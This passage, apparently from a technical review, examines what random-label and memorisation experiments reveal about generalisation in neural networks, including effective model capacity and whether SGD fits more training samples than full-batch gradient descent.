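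In their experiments it recovered known penalties on the weights of ReLU networks, unless the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also recovered two implicit effects with known formulas, early stopping in linear regression and the step-size penalty (ε/4)‖∇L‖² of full-batch gradient descent. It was less successful with dropout. A penalty on the squared norm of the weights explained only a small part of the loss gradient in networks trained with dropout on MNIST, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the originals on test data.

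The method can also miss a preference entirely. Without weight decay, the two-weight example ends at (1, 2), where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient matching there would return a penalty of zero, despite the preference for a small norm. The same problem arises at any perfect fit. Rudoler and colleagues can instead compare each update with the gradient of the loss during training, and this version recovered the step-size penalty. For the noise of small batches, their main results include only an illustration with two parameters.

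## What did training on random labels show?

Zhang and colleagues tested what networks can fit by training standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted nearly all of them. This result undermines several explanations of why networks generalise, but it is weak evidence about whether SGD tends to find simple solutions.

### Fitting labels that carry no information

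The main experiment replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one drawn at random from the ten classes. The labels were drawn once, so a dog labelled "airplane" kept that label in every epoch, and a network could learn it by memorising the picture. Milder versions randomised each label only with some probability. Other experiments altered the images, by shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way, shuffling each image differently, or replacing the pixels with random noise of the same mean and variance.

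All CIFAR-10 runs used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate and schedule for true and random labels. They turned explicit regularisers off for the random-label runs in the table and trained on true labels both with and without them.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, no regulariser | Test accuracy, true labels, weight decay | Test accuracy, true labels, weight decay and random cropping | Training accuracy, random labels |
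|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.05% | 100% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 83.00% | not reported | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 77.36% | 81.22% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | not reported | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | not reported | 99.34% |

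Networks trained on random labels classified about 10% of test images correctly, which is chance. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The networks started to fit pure noise images sooner than real images with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted the training set whatever the share of random labels, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew.

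On ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any tuning. When trained on the true labels, it reached a test accuracy of 59.8% with no explicit regularisers, 73.0% with only data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping), and 77.8% with augmentation, dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisers help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

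Some of the runs suggest that explicit regularisers can reduce how much a network fits. Dropout and weight decay together lowered Inception V3's training accuracy on random ImageNet labels from 95.2% to 91.2%. AlexNet fitted nearly all the random CIFAR-10 labels without weight decay but failed to converge on them with it.

### Why two kinds of bound become uninformative

Because large networks fitted random labels perfectly, Zhang and colleagues put the Rademacher complexity of these networks close to 1, where the generalisation bound guarantees nothing. Rademacher complexity is an average over all labellings and they drew only one, but nothing distinguished that labelling from any other. They used ten classes where the formula assumes two, but the same reasoning applies to a two-class version of the task.

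The same problem affects any bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error, not just those based on Rademacher complexity. The small Inception network reached zero training error on both true and random labels, but it misclassified 14% of test images after training on true labels and 90% after training on random ones. Any such bound must give the same value in both cases, so it has to allow for 90% test error and cannot explain why the error was only 14% with true labels.

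Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, the form of stability that Hardt and colleagues used. Its limit on the expected gap between training and test accuracy must hold for every possible training set, including randomly labelled ones, where the gap was about 90 percentage points. The limit must be at least about 0.9, which guarantees almost nothing for true labels either. A useful stability argument therefore has to take the data into account.

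### Fitting noise does not rule out a preference

When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), they informally described effective capacity as the size of the set of models that a learning procedure can reach. That set could be much smaller than the whole model class. Their experiments show that SGD can still reach functions that memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. This refutes the idea that SGD generalises because it cannot memorise, at least for networks and datasets of this size.

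SGD may still tend to find simple solutions when they exist. Random labels follow no simple rule, so a network can fit them perfectly only by memorising them. With true labels, a network can also reach a perfect fit by learning a rule that works on new images. A perfect fit to random labels doesn't show which of these two kinds of solution SGD tends to find when both are possible.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) shows how both can happen in a linear model with six weights. Each of the four training examples has one feature that no other example shares. In the "real" dataset, all the examples also share the sixth feature, which predicts the label. In the "random" dataset, that feature is always zero. The first example in the real dataset has input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and target 1, and the second has input (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) and target −1.

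Full-batch gradient descent starting from zero fits both datasets exactly. On the random one it ends at the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which store each example separately. The same weights would fit the real dataset too, but there gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8). All four examples push the last weight, which they share, in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as each of the first four. On an unseen fifth example with input (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) and target −1, the memorising weights predict 0 and those found by gradient descent predict −0.8. So gradient descent can fit a model to meaningless labels and still find a solution that generalises when the data have a pattern.

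The example involves no sampling noise, and SGD starting from zero would reach the same weights. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that generalisation depends heavily on factors other than the optimiser. When trained with SGD and no explicit regularisers, every network in the table fitted the true training labels perfectly, but test accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 85.75% depending on the architecture.

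### Simple patterns before memorisation

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on noise. In one experiment they trained a fully connected network for one epoch from 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the inputs with noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The results for real images with random labels fell between the two, which suggests that the network still used some patterns shared between images.

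They also measured how complicated the trained function was, using the critical sample ratio, which is the share of data points for which a tiny change to the input changes the predicted class. A high ratio means that many points lie close to a boundary between classes. Unlike sharpness, the ratio depends only on the function, so rescaling the weights in a way that leaves the function unchanged does not affect it.

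The critical sample ratio was higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data, and it grew during training in both cases. When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set. Accuracy then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, while the ratio rose sharply. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

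Their experiments with regularisers complicate the conclusion that explicit regularisation plays a minor role. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with real and random labels, using several regularisers at different strengths. Dropout reduced the fit to random labels the most without lowering validation accuracy on real labels. Regularisation can therefore limit memorisation of noise with little effect on learning from real data.

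Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, made the idea of simple patterns more precise for two-class problems. They compared a network's predictions F with those of a linear classifier L, using the quantity

$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L)$$

I(F;Y) is the mutual information between the network's predictions F and the true labels Y, which measures how much the predictions reveal about the labels. I(F;Y|L) measures how much they still reveal once the linear classifier's predictions L are known. If it is zero, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

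In one task, the network had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When it first performed as well as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of the information in its predictions. An artificial classifier that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random explained only 31%. So the network's resemblance to a linear classifier went beyond similar accuracy. The amount the linear classifier explained then stayed about constant, even as SGD went on to fit the whole training set.

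Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that a simple linear model can memorise exceptions without losing the rule it learns from the other examples. One coordinate of each input agrees with the label, except in a fraction p of examples, where it has the wrong sign. Each input also has a non-zero entry in one of a very large number of other coordinates, which in effect identifies the example. With 100 training examples, p = 0.1 and training started from zero, their formula gives the rule coordinate a weight of about 0.79. The identifying coordinates have weights of size 0.21 for the 90 ordinary examples and 1.79 for the 10 exceptions, where they must outweigh the rule coordinate.

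The model fits all 100 examples exactly, since 0.79 + 0.21 and 1.79 − 0.79 both equal 1. A new example's identifying coordinate will almost certainly be one that did not appear in training, so its weight is zero. The prediction then depends only on the rule and is right about 90% of the time.

Neither study shows that sampling noise causes the tendency to learn simple patterns first, because both used SGD throughout and did not compare it with full-batch gradient descent. Nakkiran and colleagues used a fairly small learning rate, which weakens the noise, and in their linear model full-batch gradient descent converges to the same weights. The evidence supports a preference for simple patterns in gradient-based training, but leaves open whether that preference is stronger with SGD.

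### What networks learn from random labels

Random labels contain no information about the classes, but the images still have structure, and networks learn some of it. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*) proved that first-layer weights come to reflect the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs centred on zero and initial weights with no preferred direction.

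The proof uses symmetry. Flipping the sign of all inputs along one principal component doesn't change the distribution of the inputs or, since the labels are random, the distribution of training runs. The flip would change the sign of any correlation between the final weights along this component and along another, so that correlation must be zero. The covariance matrix of the weights therefore has the same eigenvectors as that of the data. In experiments, the alignment also held approximately for CIFAR-10 images, with both random and real labels.

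Training on random labels can make later training faster. Maennel and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, rescaled its weights to their original norm, and then trained it on 25,000 other images. It learned the new labels faster than a network trained from scratch, whether those labels were real or random. To check the cause, they skipped the random-label stage in a smaller network and drew its initial weights from a distribution matched to the data. After 100 updates on real labels, its test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% for a network with ordinary initial weights. After 1,000 updates, the figures were 56% and 53%.

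Training on random labels sped up later learning in one setting but slowed it in another, which used a different initial scale and number of random classes. In the second setting, many units in the later layers had specialised on the first set of images and stopped responding to new ones. Widening the network reduced the problem. In both settings, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch, so the benefit was faster learning and not better generalisation.

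With data augmentation, networks trained on random labels can still learn useful internal representations. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained networks on random labels, then classified test images by comparing their internal representations with those of correctly labelled training images. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 40.6% before training to 12.4% after training without augmentation. With augmentation it rose to 76.2%, although the network still fitted every random label.

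The proposed explanation is that augmentation produces more variants of each image than the network can memorise one by one. To fit the labels, the network has to learn what the variants of an image have in common, which also helps it tell real classes apart. Only the last layers memorised the labels. The benefit was in the network's internal representations, and its predictions on test images were still useless.

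A network that fits partly wrong labels and has poor test accuracy can still have learned something general. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels and built simple classifiers from the outputs of individual layers. In some cases these classifiers had more than twice the test accuracy of the network itself, even though they were built from the same corrupted labels.

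### A case where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order from Arpit and colleagues. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs, some with wrong answers. The networks' accuracy in reproducing the wrong answers rose earlier than their accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW and Muon, which all transform the gradient before taking a step, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

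The networks eventually learned the rule as well. Keeping only the strongest periodic component of each hidden unit's weights restored near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Full-batch training can find a general rule while fitting noise. However, these runs also used weight decay, so the networks may not have learned the rule because of implicit regularisation.

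Liu and Lu explain the early order with gradients. Let G_c and G_n be the summed gradients of the clean and the noisy examples. A full-batch step follows both together, and to first order the loss per example falls at rates proportional to

$$s_c=\frac{\|G_c\|^2+G_c\cdot G_n}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{\|G_n\|^2+G_c\cdot G_n}{N_n}$$

where N_c and N_n are the numbers of clean and noisy examples. At the start of training they found that G_c·G_n was negative, so the two groups pulled partly against each other, but that both rates were positive. They attribute the faster progress on noisy examples to the small size of that group.

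The noisy group's smaller size alone cannot make s_n exceed s_c. The negative term is the same in both formulas, and dividing it by a smaller number subtracts more per example from the noisy group. The average gradient of the noisy examples must therefore be considerably larger than that of the clean ones, more than 1.5 times as large if 30% of the labels are wrong. The explanation doesn't include a reason for this difference.

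Differences between the settings could also account for much of the disagreement. In modular addition, knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer, because every remainder is still equally likely. Images have many individually informative features that a linear classifier can use. A network learning arithmetic therefore has fewer easy patterns to learn before it starts memorising.

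The batch size differs too. In full-batch training, every update includes all the wrong labels, so every step pushes towards fitting the same ones. In small-batch training, each batch contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps fit one batch's wrong labels generally doesn't help fit another's. Liu and Lu argue that this weakens or removes the early advantage of noisy labels. If so, sampling noise would delay memorisation, but they don't support the argument with a matched comparison.

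They also report the effect on MNIST, with a three-layer network and full-batch training, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. With 5% of labels wrong, accuracy after one update was 10.87% on the noisy labels and 2.86% on the clean ones. After two updates, it was 6.47% on the noisy labels and 46.29% on the clean ones.

Suppose the network had memorised nothing, and each wrong label was equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. If the network gave the correct digit for 2.86% of images, it would match the wrong label for about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of them. The same calculation for the second update gives 6.0%. Both are close to the reported figures, so the MNIST results are what we would expect if the network took a poor first step and had not begun to memorise. The arithmetic experiments are better evidence because the noisy labels stayed ahead for longer.

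The MNIST order reversed after two full-batch updates, whereas an epoch of small-batch training usually has hundreds of updates. Arpit and colleagues measured after a whole epoch, so they could not have detected such a brief effect. Their finding that validation accuracy peaks before the network fits most of the noise could therefore hold even if wrong labels had a small advantage at the start.

### What the random-label experiments left unmeasured

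Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of samples and tested whether training could fit them. On CIFAR-10, training fit all or nearly all of the random labels, so several networks had a fitting capacity of at least 50,000 randomly labelled samples. Their maximum capacity is unknown because the experiments did not add samples until the fit failed. On ImageNet, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.2%, but the training had not been tuned for random labels, so this figure does not establish a limit either.

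Zhang and colleagues trained every network with SGD and did not compare it with full-batch gradient descent. Even with that comparison, their experiments could not have revealed the kind of difference between optimisers that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later reported. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. If one of them could fit 200,000 images with SGD but only 100,000 with full-batch gradient descent, it would still reach 100% training accuracy on the 50,000 training images with either method.

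Earlier results suggested that the number of samples a network can fit depends on how it is trained. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout reduced how well networks fit noise, and fitting took disproportionately longer as the dataset grew. But these results concern explicit regularisers and training time, and none isolates the effect of SGD's sampling noise.

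## Does SGD fit more training samples than full-batch gradient descent?

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured how many samples a network can fit by adding samples until training failed, and did this with several optimisers. SGD fit more correctly labelled samples than full-batch gradient descent, plausibly because it learned a better rule for classifying the images and so had fewer exceptions to memorise. However, the published details leave some doubt about whether full-batch gradient descent had finished training when it failed.

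### How EMC measures fitting capacity

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues defined EMC as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error on average:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\tau}(T)=\max\big\{\,n\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big]\le\tau\,\big\}$$

T is the training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training. It takes a training set S and returns a trained network. S contains n samples from the data distribution D, and the average is over such training sets. Error_S is the share of S that the trained network misclassifies, and τ is the error the experimenter tolerates. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose τ and used 0.1, so a network that misclassified one training example in ten still counted as fitting the data.

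"Deep Double Descent" used EMC to predict where test error peaks. As a network grows or trains for longer, its test error often falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes roughly where EMC equals the number of training samples, when the network can only just fit them. The proposed explanation is that only one solution fits the data at that point, and forcing it to fit even slightly noisy labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. Label noise and data augmentation both make a training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak towards larger networks. Because the peak covers a range of network sizes, a loose tolerance on training error mattered little.

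Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a stricter procedure to compare the counts themselves. For each network size, they trained on a small number of samples and checked whether the network classified all of them correctly. If it did, they independently drew a larger random set, gave the network new initial weights and trained again, so that it could not build on weights that already fitted most of the new set. They continued until the network failed, and took the size of the largest set it had fitted as its EMC.

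After a failure, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained three more times with different random seeds, which makes the estimate generous. If one success in four attempts is enough, a network that fits a given number of samples in only one run out of five still passes about 59% of the time. The estimate is therefore closer to what a procedure can fit in a good run than to the average in the original definition. Repeating the analysis with a requirement of 98% training accuracy did not change the results significantly.

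A network that has not finished training looks the same as one that has reached its limit, since both misclassify some training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues trained for a fixed length, such as 500,000 SGD steps. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues instead required every run to meet three conditions:

- The norm of the gradient over all samples had to fall below a threshold. They set it by hand for each type of network, using small training sets that the network clearly fitted.
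- The average training loss had to go ten consecutive epochs without decreasing.
- The Hessian of the loss could have no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the weights are at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

### Samples and parameters

Many networks can fit all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so to find their limits, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used an image generator to make ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. They trained the networks without data augmentation or weight decay.

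On this dataset they varied the width of fully connected and two-layer convolutional networks. With random labels, both kinds fitted far fewer samples than they had parameters, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With correct labels, both fitted more samples, but only the convolutional networks could fit more samples than they had parameters.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way reduced the number of samples that convolutional networks fitted, because these networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related. It made no difference to fully connected networks, which do not use the arrangement of the pixels. So even with the same number of parameters and classes, how many samples a network can fit depends on how well its architecture suits the data.

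Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found a similar difference between real and random data in an earlier paper, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*. They fixed the number of samples and shrank a fully connected network until it could no longer fit them. For random points with random binary labels, the smallest network that could fit the samples grew in proportion to their number. For MNIST digits labelled odd or even, the smallest network was much smaller and grew more slowly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since the random data had random inputs too.

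Some networks can fit more random samples than they have parameters. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) trained fully connected networks of about 8,000 parameters on random inputs with random binary labels. After 10 million full-batch steps with Adam, the networks fitted up to about 22,000 samples, or 2.8 per parameter. Fitting a sample meant classifying it correctly by a set margin, which is stricter than 100% accuracy.

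The random inputs probably made this task easier than fitting randomly labelled images, since Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks could fit more samples when noise replaced the images. The length of training also matters: Geiger and colleagues found that with short training and many samples, some errors remained however large the network was. The finding that networks fit far fewer samples than they have parameters therefore applies to particular networks trained in particular ways.

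*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) reports that double descent appears only if the optimiser finds a minimum with sufficiently low loss, and that whether it does depends on the initial weights, the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of optimiser. If the learning rate can determine whether a network fits its training data, tuning one optimiser better than another will create a difference in their measured fitting capacity.

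A preference for simple solutions can also stop a network from fitting its training set. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves this for a regression problem with n samples of dimension d. When n is larger than roughly d³ log d, a network trained by gradient flow from small random weights ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever its width. For d = 10 this threshold is about 2,300 samples, ignoring constants. Even a network wide enough to fit every sample is then left with some training error, but it predicts new data almost as well as possible.

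This differs from linear regression, where the preference for small-norm weights never prevents a perfect fit. The theorem shows that gradient-based training can produce a simpler network that fits the data less well, even without sampling noise. But it holds only for a restricted kind of data, and wider networks did fit more samples in the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.

### SGD against full-batch gradient descent

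Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared SGD, full-batch gradient descent, Adam, AdamW (a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently) and Shampoo. Shampoo uses past gradients to estimate how the loss varies in different directions, then rescales each step to speed up progress in directions where plain gradient descent is slow.

In their main comparison, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that SGD fitted about as many correctly labelled samples as Shampoo, and both fitted more than full-batch gradient descent. With random labels, the advantage of SGD and Shampoo disappeared. The comparison used convolutional networks of several sizes on CIFAR-100, averaging the logarithm of EMC over the network sizes for each optimiser, with five trials. They also plotted EMC against network size for each optimiser on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-20MS.

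They single out SGD and Shampoo as the optimisers that fit more, which suggests that Adam and AdamW did worse even though they also train on small batches. If so, sampling noise alone does not produce the advantage. Shampoo's result also suggests that SGD may have done well because it optimised better. In that case, sampling noise would matter less than the number or direction of the weight updates.

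The abstract states that SGD "finds minima that fit more training data than full-batch gradient descent", but this held only for correct labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues mention that restriction in the section on optimisers and in the caption of the relevant chart, but not in the abstract, the introduction's list of findings or the discussion. One of them also left it out when repeating the claim in a comment on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers.

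The omission matters because random labels are the usual test of memorisation. SGD fitted about as many randomly labelled samples as full-batch gradient descent, so these results do not show that SGD increases or limits memorisation. Someone who reads only the abstract could miss this and conclude that SGD lets a network memorise more arbitrary examples. SGD and Shampoo did fit more correctly labelled samples. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that this may be related to the two optimisers' better generalisation, and report a separate correlation between fitting capacity and generalisation.

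### A rule with exceptions

An idealised example shows how an optimiser could fit more correctly labelled samples without memorising more. It is only an illustration and does not come from Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. Suppose that a network learns a general rule and also has room to memorise 5,000 exceptions. If the rule is right for a share a of the training set, the network has to memorise the remaining share, 1 − a. It can fit n samples as long as n(1 − a) is no more than 5,000, so the most it can fit is

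$$n=\frac{5{,}000}{1-a}$$

If the rule is right 90% of the time, the network can fit 50,000 samples by memorising the 5,000 that the rule gets wrong. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the network can fit 100,000 samples while still memorising only 5,000.

With random labels in ten classes, the network fits about 5,600 samples. Any rule for classifying real images is right about 10% of the time on these labels, so finding a better rule would not help an optimiser fit more samples. An optimiser that gives the network more room to memorise should fit more samples with both real and random labels.

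| Network | Samples fitted, correct labels | Samples fitted, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right 90% of the time, room for 5,000 exceptions | 50,000 | 5,556 |
| Rule right 95% of the time, room for 5,000 exceptions | 100,000 | 5,556 |
| Rule right 90% of the time, room for 6,000 exceptions | 60,000 | 6,667 |

The results for SGD and full-batch gradient descent differ in a similar way to the first two rows. This similarity is the best reason to think that SGD found better rules rather than memorising more.

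In practice, the rule also improves as the training set grows, which makes the differences between optimisers larger. Suppose its error rate is 10% at 50,000 samples and falls in proportion to 1/√n. The network can then fit 50,000 samples, as before. If a better optimiser halves the error rate at every size, the network can fit 200,000 samples, because the rule is wrong on only 2.5% of them, which is still 5,000 exceptions. Under these assumptions, the number of exceptions grows more slowly than the number of samples, which would also explain why Spigler and colleagues found that the smallest network for MNIST grew more slowly than the training set.

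The tolerance for training error also matters more with correct labels than with random ones. If 98% training accuracy is enough, the network with the 90% rule can fit 62,500 samples instead of 50,000, and the one with the 95% rule can fit about 167,000 instead of 100,000. With random labels, the count rises only from 5,556 to 5,682. At the 10% tolerance that Nakkiran and colleagues used, a network whose rule is right 90% of the time could fit any number of samples without memorising any. EMC is therefore not very informative about networks that generalise well unless the tolerance is strict.

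The example is too simple in at least one respect. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues randomly merged the classes of CIFAR-100 to make versions with fewer classes. Correct labels were harder to fit with more classes, which the example can explain, since a rule is less accurate when the distinctions are finer. But random labels were easier to fit with more classes, and the example implies the opposite. A guess is right half the time with two classes and 1% of the time with 100, so the network in the example should fit 10,000 samples with two classes and only about 5,050 with 100.

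Their explanation is that having few classes forces the network to give the same random label to many dissimilar images, which goes against its bias towards correct labels. How hard it is to memorise an exception would then depend on what else the network has learned, which somewhat weakens the inference from random labels. An optimiser could give a network more room to memorise and also make it more resistant to wrong labels, and the two effects could cancel out on random labels. Nothing in the study indicates that this happened, but equal fits to random labels do not rule it out.

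### Had full-batch gradient descent finished training?

Full-batch gradient descent may have fitted fewer samples because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained it less well. They report tuning the learning rate and batch size for each setup. The published grid has batch sizes of 32, 64, 128 and 256, learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01 for SGD, and a wider range of learning rates for Adam and AdamW. It lists no separate range for full-batch gradient descent. They could also try four batch sizes at each learning rate with SGD, but only one with full-batch gradient descent.

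Training settings that work well for small batches can work poorly for large ones. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* that full-batch gradient descent with default settings produced networks that neither trained nor generalised well.

The requirement that the loss stop falling for ten epochs is also much weaker for full-batch gradient descent, because it makes only one update per epoch. With 50,000 samples, ten epochs of SGD contain about 2,000 updates at a batch size of 256 and about 16,000 at a batch size of 32. If Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues applied the rule as they describe it, a full-batch run could meet this condition after ten updates without progress. This is an inference from the published rule, and they do not report any run that stopped too early.

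Full-batch training often goes ten updates without progress. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain why the loss can rise for a while and then resume falling. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step with learning rate ε multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − εh. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot but end up closer to the minimum. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step takes them farther away. Steps overshoot by more each time once the curvature exceeds 2/ε, which is 200 here.

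Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches this limit, and then stays there. The loss goes up and down between updates but still falls over longer periods. In one run at a learning rate of 0.01, the loss spiked about 215 updates after the curvature crossed the limit, then kept falling unevenly. A small network took between 1,000 and 3,700 updates to reach 99% accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, depending on the learning rate.

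The other two conditions offer some protection. A run whose loss is jumping around usually has a large gradient, so the gradient condition may stop it from counting as finished. But the gradient can be small on a long, shallow slope, where the loss is still falling slowly.

Because the Hessian condition allows slightly negative curvature, a saddle point that SGD would leave within the waiting period could be mistaken for a minimum in full-batch training. Suppose the weights are near a saddle point with a curvature of −0.009, which the condition permits, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each update multiplies the distance from the saddle point by 1.00009, so the distance doubles after about 7,700 updates. SGD with a batch size of 32 and 50,000 samples makes that many updates in five epochs. Full-batch gradient descent needs about 7,700 epochs, and in ten epochs the distance grows by only 0.09%.

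Negative curvature is also hard to interpret in ReLU networks. Geiger and colleagues measured the Hessian of ReLU networks close to the point where fitting fails, which is where an EMC measurement ends. About 10% of the eigenvalues were negative at the end of training. They suggest that the kinks in the ReLU function can hold the weights in place despite negative curvature, and that training may also not have finished. In networks with a smooth activation function, only 11 of 2,232 eigenvalues were negative after 10 million steps, and all 11 were tiny.

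The random-label results are evidence against full-batch gradient descent having had too little training. Zhang and colleagues found that networks take somewhat longer to fit random labels than correct ones. If the full-batch runs had stopped much too early, we would expect them to do worse than SGD on random labels too, but they did not.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the training sets near the limit are much smaller when the labels are random. In the idealised example, the limits are about 5,600 samples for random labels and 50,000 for correct ones. With a batch size of 32, SGD makes about 174 updates per epoch with random labels and 1,563 with correct ones, while full-batch gradient descent makes one. SGD's lead in updates is therefore about nine times as large with correct labels. A shortage of updates could in principle have a noticeable effect with correct labels but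 not with random ones.

Geiger and colleagues found that the number of random samples a network could fit depended only mildly on the choice between Adam and SGD, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, though they do not show the data for this. They do show that SGD on batches of up to 1,024 samples, run for one million updates, and full-batch Adam, run for two million, gave very similar limits. This agrees with what Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found for random labels, in a setting where full-batch training had plenty of updates. Geiger and colleagues did not compare optimisers on real images, where the advantage of SGD appeared.

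The size of SGD's advantage is also hard to judge. The main chart averages logarithms over network sizes, which gives a geometric mean. If SGD raised that mean by 12% across six network sizes, it could have fitted 12% more samples at every size, or twice as many at one size and the same number at the others. A doubling at only one size might reflect an unlucky choice of learning rate for that network. The charts by network size are more informative, but Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do not tabulate the counts or state how far SGD was ahead. CIFAR-100 also has only 50,000 training images, which limits the count under either method for networks that could fit more.

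There seem to be no direct replications of the optimiser comparison and no published reviews of the paper. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call their approach "broad but shallow" because they tested many factors with few settings for each. They also note that different criteria for a perfect fit might give slightly different EMC values. Their experiments took about 3,000 GPU hours in total, which is not much for so many datasets, architectures and optimisers.

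A fairer test would take much more computation. With a batch size of 128 and 50,000 samples, 100 epochs of SGD contain about 39,000 updates. Full-batch gradient descent would need about 39,000 passes through the training set to make as many updates, which is 391 times as much computation. The experimenter would also have to tune the full-batch learning rate separately and repeat the process at several sample sizes.

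Varying the batch size within SGD is an alternative that takes less compute. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the batch size but did not report EMC for each value, so their results do not show whether networks fit more samples with a batch size of 32 than with 256. One would expect them to if the strength of the sampling noise were responsible for SGD's advantage.

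## Do batch size and learning rate change how much noise a network memorises?

The learning rate can determine whether a model fits its data, even when suitable weights exist. For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and outputs uv. It is trained on one example with target y, under the loss ½(uv − y)². Every pair with uv = y fits exactly, and the curvature of the loss at such a pair is u² + v². Gradient descent with learning rate ε can settle there only if the curvature is below 2/ε, the limit that Cohen and colleagues studied. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4.

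If the target is 1, the pair (1, 1) has a curvature of 2 and is stable. The pair (4, 0.25) fits just as well, but its curvature is about 16, so gradient descent cannot settle there. A run that starts at (2, 0) ends near (1.5, 0.7), where the curvature is about 2.6.

If the target is 3, the flattest exact solution is u = v = √3. Its curvature is 6, which is above the limit, so no exact solution is stable. A run that starts at (1, 1), where the output is 1, jumps to (2, 2), where the output is 4, then returns to (1, 1) and repeats this cycle forever. With a learning rate of 0.3, the limit rises to about 6.7, and a run from the same starting point fits the target.

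The flattest solution for a target y has a curvature of 2|y|, so a stable fit requires ε|y| to be at most 1. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that when ε|y| is greater than 1, gradient descent fails to converge to a solution from almost every starting point. The model can represent any target, but training with learning rate ε can only fit targets of size up to about 1/ε. The linear model w₁ + 2w₂ has a curvature of 5 whatever the target, so any learning rate below 0.4 fits every target.

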